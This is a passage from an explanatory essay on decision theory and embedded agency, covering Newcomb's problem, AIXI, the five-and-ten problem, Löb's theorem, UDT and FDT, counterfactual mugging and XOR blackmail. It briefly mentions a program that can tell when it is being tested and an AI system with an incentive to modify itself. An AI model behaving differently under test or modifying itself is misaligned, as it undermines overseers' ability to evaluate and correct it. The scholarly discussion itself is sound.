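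AIXI can partly handle the original problem. A short program that pays a million for one box and a thousand for two would match every result against a perfect Predictor, although it treats the act as the cause of the million. This no longer works if both boxes are transparent, because the outcome depends on the agent's policy as well as its act. The Predictor fills the boxes after forecasting how the agent would react to their contents. But a program of the kind AIXI considers has to output what the agent sees before it reads what the agent does next, so the contents can't depend on the coming act. If the agent has always found the million and always left the $1,000, one program that fits this record puts the million there unconditionally. The agent would gain by taking both boxes if that program were correct, but the real Predictor would not have put the million there for an agent that habitually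 takes both.

If the Predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent, or by analysing how the agent decides, then something outside the agent is also working out the agent's decision. The Predictor doesn't have to think like the agent to do this. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats the agent's decision function as an input to the Predictor's own. Demski and Garrabrant call a problem *Newcomblike* when another part of the environment behaves like the agent, either because it is very similar to the agent or because it contains a good model of it. They mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over its exact copies, and less over things that resemble it less, but they don't know how to make this precise.

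Finally, a world that contains both the agent and a detailed model of the agent is larger than the agent. To represent that world completely, the agent would have to represent itself, the Predictor, and the Predictor's model of it. A complete self-model would already be as big as the agent, leaving no room for the rest. An embedded agent therefore can't count on having the true environment among its hypotheses, although standard results about Bayesian learning assume the true environment is included.

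The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own acts by the same rules it uses for everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analyse a version called joint AIXI, which looks for programs that generate the entire sequence of acts, observations and rewards. They test it on a very simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the reward is the same digit. For some sequences of acts, joint AIXI never reliably learns that the reward copies the act. Rescaling its predictions so that they add up to 1 lets it learn this environment and every other deterministic one. The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the acts. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, and whether it behaves well in practice is an open question.

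### A copy can play the Predictor's part

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem with different trappings. In his version, each of two separated prisoners may take a transparent box containing $1,000. If a prisoner leaves the box alone, the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. Lewis starts from Newcomb's condition for getting the million and changes it one step at a time:

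1. The agent gets the million if a Predictor forecasts that it will leave the thousand.
2. Nobody has to make an actual forecast. It is enough that some process takes place whose result could justify one. The process can happen before, during or after the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it.
3. The best process of this kind is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of its situation and seeing what the replica does.
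4. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

The last step gives the prisoner's dilemma: the agent gets the million if the other prisoner leaves the thousand.

Lewis allowed a replica to be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. The replica needn't be very accurate. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The two conceptions of rationality conflict whenever the prisoner's probability that the replica is right, averaged over the two choices, is above (1 + r)/2. If value is proportional to money, this threshold is 0.5005, the same as for the Predictor. Below it, both conceptions imply that the prisoner should take the thousand.

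Lewis would take the thousand in both problems, however alike the prisoners were. His argument makes some combinations of views hard to defend, though it doesn't settle who is right. Someone who takes one box because one-boxers usually get rich has the same reason to cooperate with a partner who thinks alike. Neal thinks the prisoner's dilemma is closer to a simplified, impersonal variant of Newcomb's problem than to the original. He uses that variant to argue for causal reasoning, and he thinks prisoners should defect.

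The resemblance is greatest in the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, where the players are exact copies. If they are copies of one deterministic program and receive the same input, they must make the same choice. Either both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, or both defect and get $1,000 each. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that follows CDT and reasons, "My action will not affect that of my twin." It therefore defects, as does its twin by the same reasoning, and each gets $1,000.

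A causal theorist will appeal to dominance again, since defecting pays $1,000 more whether the twin cooperates or defects. But this argument relies on a case in which the agent defects while its twin cooperates. That would be surprising for two people who think alike, but it is a contradiction for two runs of the same deterministic program on the same input, so CDT's calculation gives weight to an outcome that can't occur.

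*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own acts along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it cooperates with its twin. Meulemans and colleagues expect similarity to be common among real agents. Several AI systems can come from the same base model, just as relatives share genes, and agents with separate origins can arrive at the same solution to the same task. They also prove that an agent which favours simple hypotheses, as AIXI does, will expect some similarity between itself and its surroundings from the start. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two different ones, because the two descriptions overlap. These arguments would not persuade a two-boxer to treat evidence as influence, but they make situations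 like Newcomb's problem much less exotic.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

In the original problem, the Predictor doesn't tell the agent its prediction. If it did, the agent could do the opposite. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the Predictor can't both share its prediction with an agent that does this and be accurate.

Transparent boxes have the same effect as an announcement, because the agent can read the forecast off the contents. Neal notes that this version of the problem is not entirely coherent. There are four policies the agent could follow, and they differ in which forecasts can come true:

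| Agent's policy | Forecast of one-boxing (agent sees the million) | Forecast of two-boxing (agent sees an empty box) |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box whatever it sees** | Correct | Wrong |
| **Take both whatever it sees** | Wrong | Correct |
| **Take one if it sees the million, both if not** | Correct | Correct |
| **Take both if it sees the million, one if not** | Wrong | Wrong |

No Predictor can be right about an agent with the last policy, however much it knows. With the third policy, the Predictor is right either way, so it can control the agent's act by choosing what to show. The agent has some control too, because a good choice of policy leaves the Predictor with only those options that suit the agent.

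The forecast causes trouble because it is part of the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong. Every possible map will be inaccurate, however skilled the mapmaker. The liar paradox, "This sentence is not true", has the same form.

Two agents that try to predict each other run into similar limits. Suppose Ann and Bob are programs, and each runs the other's code to the end before deciding what to do. Ann's run must take longer than Bob's, because it includes Bob's, and Bob's must take longer than Ann's for the same reason, so neither ever finishes. Faster computers wouldn't help, and in some games even unlimited computing power wouldn't. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, Ann and Bob can't each foresee the other's move and play whatever beats it, because no two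 moves beat each other.

Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting the players randomise. Each can play rock, paper and scissors with probability one third and know that the other is doing the same. They then predict each other's probabilities correctly without predicting the moves.

AIXI can't take part in this kind of mutual prediction, because another AIXI in its environment would be uncomputable and so would fit none of its hypotheses. MIRI researchers found a way round this with *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about what randomised programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random with suitable probabilities. A program can approximate the oracle better and better over time. If AIXI and the environments it considers all have access to such an oracle, AIXI can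 consider worlds that contain other agents like it. Meulemans and colleagues use this construction to show that their idealised agents can form consistent predictions of one another. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective oracles are an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness, but they count it as a serious limitation that the resulting agent has unlimited computing power, which no agent inside a physical world has.

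### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can predict itself faces a problem even without a Predictor. Suppose it can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It should obviously take the $10, but it is difficult to explain how an agent that knows its own workings reaches that conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant call this the five-and-ten problem.

Suppose the agent knows its own source code and can work out that it will take the $10. To compare the options it also needs the value of taking the $5. EDT calculates this from conditional probabilities, such as the probability of getting $5 given that the agent takes the $5 bill:

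P(gets $5 | takes $5 bill) = P(takes $5 bill and gets $5) / P(takes $5 bill) = 0/0

The agent is certain that it won't take the $5, so the probability of any outcome given that it does is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The standard Bayesian model makes this certainty hard to avoid because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a known deterministic program outputs. CDT's formula doesn't contain this division, but it does need the probability of what would happen if the agent took the $5. If the agent can prove it won't, taking the $5 is logically impossible, and most theories of counterfactuals don't cover logical impossibilities.

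An agent can avoid probabilities and reason by proof. Suppose a universe pays 5 if the agent outputs 5 and 10 if it outputs 10, and the agent knows both its own source code and the universe's. It spends a long time searching for proofs that "if the agent outputs 5 it gets x, and if it outputs 10 it gets y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. This looks safe because one wouldn't expect the agent to find a proof that outputting 5 pays more.

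If the search is long enough, however, the agent always takes the $5. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. MIRI's researchers cite it often because, as MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains, it illustrates the self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem is then:

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P. Now let P be the statement "if the agent outputs 5 it gets 5, and if it outputs 10 it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

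1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and outputs 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't output 10. In classical logic an "if … then" statement with a false first part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much, because steps 1 to 4 use only the two source codes.
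6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The logic is valid. Once the agent has taken the $5, "if it outputs 10 it gets 0" and "if it outputs 10 it gets 10" are both true, because it never outputs 10. The mistake is to use such a statement to judge what would have happened if the agent had taken the $10.

The agent chooses the $5 because of the order of the checks in its code. If it looked first for proofs that favour outputting 10, and took the $5 by default, the same argument would lead it to output 10, even in a universe that paid more for 5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for proofs from shortest to longest and uses the first it finds about both options. In the simple universe this agent takes the $10, since it is very easy to prove what each bill pays. But if the universe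 computes the same payoffs in a more complicated way, the proof of the real payoffs gets longer while the spurious proof hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

In the discussion *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a commenter examines a proposed fix that leaves the agent's source code out of the assumptions it may use in proofs. The agent can then no longer prove what it will do, and the Löbian argument fails at step 5. The commenter adds that this works by restoring the barrier between the agent and the world. That may be acceptable when the agent is only choosing between two bills, but it is less attractive when a Predictor is reading the agent's source code, because the agent would have to ignore the code that the forecast depends on.

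Another response is that no real agent is completely certain of its own acts. Even if it knows its code, it can't be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. With a little uncertainty, the probability of the neglected act is no longer zero and the division has an answer, but that answer may still be a bad guide. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose it puts the chance of that at one in a million. It can now calculate the expected utility of going right, but the calculation covers only cases in which it is damaged. The result is terrible, so the agent goes left, even though the right-hand path might be much better. Its belief that only damage would send it right is true because the agent acts on that belief.

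Uncertainty about the situation does not get rid of spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason the same way about the case in which it does.

Experience may not correct the error either. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant gives an example with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market. Suppose one trader has most of the money and bets that the agent would do badly if it took the $10. The agent trusts the market's probabilities and takes the $5. The bet is void because the agent didn't take the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. A commenter on the post points out that this example no longer works if the market must give probability 1 to everything the system has already proved.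 That helps when the payoffs are provable, but Garrabrant was interested in agents that have to learn what their options are worth because they can't prove it. Occasional random actions would give the agent some data, but a Predictor may respond differently to a random act than to a habitual one.

People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows they will take it may think something absurd about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the five", but that thought is still a reason to take the $10. The example matters to Demski and Garrabrant because everything about the situation is known and the right answer is obvious, yet there is still no satisfactory formal account of how an agent inside the situation reaches it. They don't expect future machines to get stuck on this choice.

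### Are predictors realistic, and do they leave a choice?

Many philosophers think Newcomb's problem is too far-fetched to teach us anything. Neal quotes three of them. The evidentialist Arif Ahmed calls it a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. J. L. Mackie thought no conceivable situation could fully satisfy the usual description. José Luis Bermúdez challenges anyone who takes the problem seriously to describe a case in full, including how a rational agent could acquire the conditional probabilities it requires.

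An ordinary statistical predictor can exceed the accuracy threshold of 0.5005, which answers part of this. Nozick assumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take only one.

Bermúdez's demand about the agent's probabilities is harder to meet, as Neal shows with a story that other philosophers wrote to argue for one-boxing. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 percent of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and the contestant says yes. She then watches her classmates scoff at a previous player who took one box. She can infer that philosophy students nearly always take both, that Cassandra knows this, and that the opaque box is empty. She learns nothing more about the box from her own choice, so under both EDT and CDT she should take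 the $1,000 as well.

Neal tries to fix the story by making her a former military intelligence officer who has just joined the department and hasn't heard what the other students think. Her own choice could then be a clue to what philosophy students usually do. But she might also think that her background makes her unusual, and that Cassandra's record with other students is little evidence about her. A realistic Newcomb problem needs an agent who knows how good the predictor is and knows of nothing that sets her apart from the people it has predicted before. Neal believes he can describe such cases in detail. They are possible, but harder to construct than the low threshold suggests.

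Lewis answered people who refuse to reason about what he called "goofball cases" by pointing out that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common". If he is right that prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems, then Newcomb problems are common too. But this depends on how closely the people in them resemble each other, and in many real dilemmas the resemblance may not be close enough.

The objection is much weaker when the agent is a piece of software. Anyone with access to a program can copy it, give the copy the same input and see what it does. The copy serves as Lewis's replica. If the program is deterministic and the copy's situation is identical, the forecast will be perfect, and making it requires no theory of psychology. A program that uses random numbers, or can tell when it is being tested, is harder to predict, but a predictor only has to be somewhat better than chance.

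Programs can also read each other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited time and memory. He used it to show that programs able to write proofs about one another can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem makes this seemingly circular reasoning work, as it did for the agent that took the $5, but here the result is good for both players. Neither program has to run the other, so they also avoid the endless simulation that Ann and Bob got stuck in.

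If someone can foresee an agent's choice, the agent may seem to have no real choice to make. Mackie thought it pointless to ask what a person should do in Newcomb's problem if their character has already settled what they will do. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that the agent decides before the prediction, even if the agent hasn't yet considered the question, because thinking it over only reveals a view the agent already had. Neal finds this contrary to common sense, since people do reconsider and change their views. He requires only that the agent be free in the ordinary sense, and a choice can be free in that sense even if something determines it. A Predictor can foresee that someone will change their mind without preventing them from doing so.

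The worry is more serious for a program, because it can only do what its code makes it do. The forum post *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* separates two questions. An observer outside the problem can ask which of several programs would win the most money, and this involves no contradiction because each program makes a definite choice. A program inside the problem that asks what it would win by choosing differently may be asking about something impossible. Demski and Garrabrant accept that the view from outside is easier, but they think it assumes most of the answer, because anyone who imagines different agents in the same situation has already decided where the agent stops and the world begins.

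Herrmann looks for an account of control that an agent could apply from its own point of view. In his account, the agent's alternatives are the things it is still uncertain about, whether or not the laws of nature leave them open. Roughly, the agent controls whether it takes an option if its confidence that it will take the option rises and falls with how desirable it finds the option. An agent can meet this condition even when a Predictor knows exactly what it will do, because the Predictor's knowledge doesn't reduce the agent's uncertainty. But Herrmann deliberately excludes possibilities to which the agent assigns probability zero, so his account can't help an agent that has already proved which bill it will take.

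## Does it help to choose a policy instead of an act?

Before the Predictor makes its forecast, an agent that follows CDT will pay a great deal for a contract that forces it to take one box. Several newer theories are meant to give the agent the same benefit without a contract. Under these theories, the agent works out which policy or decision procedure would have the best results and then acts on it, even if it first hears of the game after the boxes have been filled.

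Most of these theories developed outside philosophy departments, on LessWrong, a discussion site that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. His *timeless decision theory* (TDT) came first. A TDT agent regards its choice as the output of an abstract computation, and assumes that this output is the same wherever the computation runs, including inside a Predictor. It therefore takes one box. Yudkowsky was slow to publish the details, and in August 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had little hope of seeing them soon, posted an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. It became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT).

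### Updateless decision theory

Dai imagines the agent as an algorithm S. It receives a string X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it, perhaps in several places. Whatever S returns for X, it returns in all of those places, and any subroutine that is logically equivalent to S returns it too. For each possible Y, the agent estimates the probability P_Y(E) of every history E that the world might have if S returned Y. It then returns the Y with the highest value of

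Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where U(E) is the utility of the history. If the agent doesn't know which program its world is, it spreads its weight over many programs.

Newcomb's problem becomes a program that calls the agent's decision procedure, S, twice, once when the Predictor fills the box and once when the agent chooses. If the Predictor is right 99 percent of the time, returning "one box" has an expected value of $990,000 and returning "both" has an expected value of $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

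The theory is "updateless" because the agent doesn't eliminate possible worlds when it sees X. It may ignore a world in which nothing depends on its answer to X, and in ordinary cases this has the same effect as updating. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability of red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The best policy over all possible draw orders is to answer with the fraction of remaining balls that are red, so 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same answers.

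Dai's original rule picks the output for each input separately, which can fail when copies of the agent need to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and another sees 2, and they win $10 if one answers A and the other B. Neither number alone gives a reason to prefer either letter, so the agent may answer A to both. Dai's later version avoids this by comparing whole policies. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an agent that calculates the expected utility of every mapping f from inputs to outputs, finds the best one, f*, and returns f*(X) on receiving X. The agent can then choose the mapping "A for 1, B for 2".

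### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *Functional Decision Theory* for academic philosophers, and framed their theory as a relative of CDT. They represent the agent's beliefs by a probability distribution P and a graph G that records which things depend on which. The operation do(Z = z) sets a variable Z to the value z and changes only what lies downstream of Z in the graph. With V for utility and x for what the agent has observed, the two rules are:

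- CDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: choose the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

A CDT agent imagines changing its own act, which is a physical event, whereas an FDT agent imagines changing the output of a mathematical function and everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *subjunctive dependence*. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other, because both depend on the same sum. Their colours have no such connection, even if both calculators happen to be pink.

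In Newcomb's problem the Predictor has a good model of the agent, so the forecast and the act both depend on the agent's decision function. When the agent imagines that function returning "both", it also imagines an empty box. It calculates the same expected payoffs as a UDT agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so it takes one box. For the same reason, it cooperates with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma.

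It also smokes in the smoking lesion case, because the lesion doesn't result from a prediction of what the agent will decide. Gibbard and Harper had thought that a rational agent could not both one-box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two problems differ in an important way even by CDT's standards. A CDT agent would gladly sign the one-boxing contract in advance, but it would see no use in a contract not to smoke, since signing would not change its chance of having the lesion.

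### Transparent boxes

In the *transparent Newcomb problem*, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The Predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the $1,000,000. Otherwise, it leaves that box empty.

Suppose the agent sees the million. Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. EDT gives the same figures, because the agent already knows what is in the box and its choice gives no further evidence about the contents. Both kinds of agent therefore take both boxes. A Predictor that is right 99 percent of the time will usually foresee this and leave the box empty, so these agents average $11,000.

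An agent that follows UDT compares policies by their expected value before it observes anything. The policy of taking one box if the million is there and both if it isn't has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, so the agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million. An agent that follows FDT does the same, because it reasons that if its procedure returned "both" on seeing a full box, the box would probably have been empty.

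Yudkowsky and Soares try to make this less strange with a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy, and the agent values survival at $1,000,000. Followers of CDT and EDT would see no reason to pay once they reached the city, so the driver detects this in advance and leaves without them. The stakes and the forecast match those of the transparent boxes, yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions about these cases depend too much on how the story is told. They admit that the driver has also saved the agent's life. A two-boxer can reply that this fully explains the difference, because people pay the driver out of gratitude or because they gave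 their word, and they owe the Predictor nothing.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov extended the idea in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). The Predictor, Omega, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay after tails. Omega never lies, the agent hadn't heard of the game before, and the two will not meet again.

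In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent that leaves the $1,000 gets a million dollars, but here the agent that pays gets nothing in return. CDT and EDT value paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, so agents that follow them refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth $0. An agent that follows UDT therefore pays, as does one that follows FDT if its model of the world still includes the case in which the coin landed heads. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined, though Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the game will be played repeatedly.

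A policy of paying can be worthwhile even if Omega predicts imperfectly. Suppose the policy raises, by d, the probability that Omega expects payment. It then adds 0.5 × $10,000 × d to the expected payoff and costs 0.5 × $100 in expectation, so it is worth having whenever d is above 0.01.

Followers of CDT and EDT would agree to pay if asked before the toss, but refuse after it. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency and warns that an AI system of this kind would have an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. The inconsistency explains why an agent might wish it had become the kind that pays, but it doesn't by itself give an agent that has already seen tails a reason to pay. The dispute over updatelessness is largely about whether that agent should pay.

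### XOR blackmail

In the cases so far, agents that follow EDT do at least as well on average as those that follow CDT. A story that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reverses this. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. Let the chance that the rumour is true be 1 percent. An honest and infallible predictor finds out, and then sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true:

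- the house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter
- the house has termites, and the homeowner will not pay on receiving it

"XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two". The letter explains all this, and the homeowner receives it.

Under EDT, the homeowner pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Given the letter and a payment, there are no termites and the loss is $1,000. Given the letter and a refusal, the house certainly has termites and the loss is $1,000,000. Under CDT, the homeowner refuses, because paying can't remove termites and adds $1,000 to the loss whether or not the house has them.

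UDT and FDT also lead to refusal. A homeowner whose policy is to pay loses $1,000,000 in 1 percent of cases and $1,000 in the other 99 percent, an average loss of $10,990. A homeowner whose policy is to refuse loses $1,000,000 in 1 percent of cases and nothing otherwise, an average loss of $10,000. Those who pay receive the letter 99 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for those who refuse, but the policy doesn't change how often they have termites. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because a homeowner who follows EDT pays even with perfect knowledge of their own beliefs and desires.

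The table gives each theory's advice and, in brackets, the average result of following it. The Predictor is right 99 percent of the time in the problems with boxes and always right in the others.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million in view | Counterfactual mugging, after tails | XOR blackmail, letter received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Take both ($11,000) | Take both ($11,000) | Refuse ($0) | Refuse (−$10,000) |
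| **EDT** | Take one ($990,000) | Take both ($11,000) | Refuse ($0) | Pay (−$10,990) |
| **UDT** | Take one ($990,000) | Take one ($990,010) | Pay ($4,950) | Refuse (−$10,000) |
| **FDT** | Take one ($990,000) | Take one ($990,010) | Pay ($4,950) | Refuse (−$10,000) |

These averages cover every situation that each kind of agent might face. Someone who judges a decision by its results in the agent's actual situation will calculate different averages.

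### Sorting the theories with causal graphs

UDT and FDT differ from CDT in more than one way, and it isn't obvious which difference produces which result. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these differences. An ordinary causal graph has arrows from causes to effects. A *mechanised* graph also adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which determines how that variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule.

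Call the decision D, the decision rule R, the prediction P and the utility U. In Newcomb's problem, R determines D. It also influences P, because the Predictor responds to what kind of agent it is facing. D and P together determine U. The theories use this one graph in different ways:

- Under EDT, the agent conditions on D. Its choice is evidence about R, which is evidence about P, so one-boxing looks better.
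- Under CDT, the agent intervenes on D. This cuts the arrow from R to D, so the choice carries no information about P, and two-boxing looks better.
- Under FDT, the agent intervenes on R. Both D and P change, and one-boxing looks better.

Letting the agent see into the box adds an arrow from the prediction P to the decision D. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if the agent evaluates its decision rule R without conditioning on what it has observed. Evaluating the rule and not conditioning on the observation are both necessary for one-boxing. If an agent compared decision rules but took as given that it sees a million, it would find that no rule could change the prediction, and it would take both boxes.

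Whether to update is one choice in building a theory. The other is whether to condition, to intervene in a physical causal model, or to intervene in a *logical-causal* model, in which changing what a program does changes it everywhere the program runs. Together they give six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Both | Cooperate |
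| **CDT** | Both | Both | Defect |
| **FDT with updating** | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **FDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, whether an agent one-boxes depends only on whether it is updateless. An updateless version of CDT one-boxes because the Predictor's forecast physically depends on the agent's decision rule. Updatelessness makes no difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma, since neither player observes anything before choosing. An agent with a causal theory cooperates there only if it treats the twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own.

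The graph includes an intervention on R, which assumes, as two-boxers will recognize, that the agent can change something already in place when the Predictor examined it. Under CDT in its usual form, an agent choosing now cannot do this. The graph therefore makes the disagreement precise but doesn't show who is right.

The graphs also show when a problem is well defined. If the Predictor forecasts the decision itself, and the agent sees the forecast before deciding, P and D depend on each other, so the arrows form a loop and the agent can make every forecast wrong. MacDermott and colleagues propose that an accurate prediction should always depend on the decision rule, R. A forecast of how the agent would react to a full box depends only on R, and the box's contents then affect D, so there is no loop. All three variants above meet this condition. Omega responds to what the agent would do if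 asked for $100, and the blackmailer responds to what the homeowner would do on receiving a letter, whether or not the request is made or the letter is sent.

An agent using EDT can learn which graph is right by observing what similar agents choose and what they get. For CDT, it would need an experiment that assigns choices at random, in a way the Predictor couldn't foresee, and for updateless CDT, one that assigns decision rules. FDT would require an experiment that reveals the effects of changing a logical fact, and no one knows what that experiment would be. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only observational data, and it seems to differ from FDT only on problems whose definition philosophers already question, such as the smoking lesion. It also avoids EDT's mistake in XOR blackmail, because it compares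 the two policies before the letter arrives.

### Supposing the impossible

If an agent's decision function returns "one box" for a given input, it does so by mathematical necessity. To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent has to suppose that the function returns "both" for the same input, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159. The five-and-ten problem arises from this difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions FDT's main drawback, but they think the gap is technical. Mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though it may be true, which would make its falsehood impossible. And the agent only needs to answer narrow questions about how a predictor would have responded to a different output.

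Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). When mathematicians suppose something impossible, they usually want to derive a contradiction, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million. An agent could restrict what follows from the supposition, but it would presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which rule the supposition out. Its degrees of belief would then no longer obey the laws of probability, and theorems about expected utility that assume those laws may not apply.

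The twin prime example only partly helps Yudkowsky and Soares. Mathematicians can weigh both possibilities because they don't know which is true, but an agent that follows FDT is supposed to be almost certain that it will one-box and still give a sensible answer about two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by giving the agent a graph that already shows what depends on its output. With the right graph, the calculations in the table work, but they concede that nobody yet knows how to construct one in general, or whether it can be done satisfactorily within this framework.

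Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares need the impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that two-boxes in this problem, which is false but possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They replied that the Predictor forecasts the function the agent actually has, so for the forecast to match the act, the agent must still imagine that predictors of its actual function forecast something else. This reply works if the agent holds fixed which function the Predictor examined, but it is weaker if the agent imagines having always been a different kind of agent, which is roughly how updateless CDT works.

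### Which processes run the same procedure?

FDT also requires a fact about which physical systems compute the agent's decision function. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there may be no such fact. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign, both calculators add; otherwise, the second computes the negative of the sum. What the second calculator computes therefore depends on how people read its display, and it would be odd if what an agent ought to do depended on that.

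Dai's approach offers a partial answer, because it doesn't require the two processes to be identical. If a subroutine always returns the first bit of what S returns, or the same answer as S on some inputs, choosing S's output still partly determines what the subroutine does. By this test, both calculators depend on the same sum, however anyone reads them. But to apply the test to a real predictor, the agent must know what the predictor would have done if the agent's function had returned something else, and nobody has a good account of that kind of supposition.

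The issue affects Newcomb's problem itself. The statistical predictors that Neal describes go by what people in each category usually do, and don't model anyone's reasoning. Neal thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares have a very different predictor in mind, and that FDT perhaps recommends two-boxing against a statistical one. If so, FDT recommends different choices against two predictors with the same record, and its followers will end up poorer than one-boxers against the statistical one, just as followers of CDT do. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by arguing that one-boxing must be right once we assume that the agent and the Predictor depend on the same decision procedure. That is a fair defence of the standard example as Yudkowsky and Soares understand it. But Neal points out that the usual statement of the problem gives only the Predictor's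 record, which isn't enough to establish that assumption.

### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known example has two open boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but the agent can see a bomb in it that will kill them painfully if they take it. A Predictor put a bomb in Left if it forecast that the agent would take Right on seeing one there, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take Left. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, so the choice can't affect their reputation or any future game.

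CDT and EDT both tell the agent to pay the $100 and live. FDT tells it to take Left. An agent with a policy of taking Left dies once in 10²⁴ games and otherwise loses nothing, while a policy of taking Right costs $100 in nearly every game. Taking Left is the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than about $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that the agent isn't gambling, since it knows exactly what each box will do. He thinks any acceptable theory should respect a principle he calls guaranteed payoffs, under which an agent certain of the outcomes should choose the better one.

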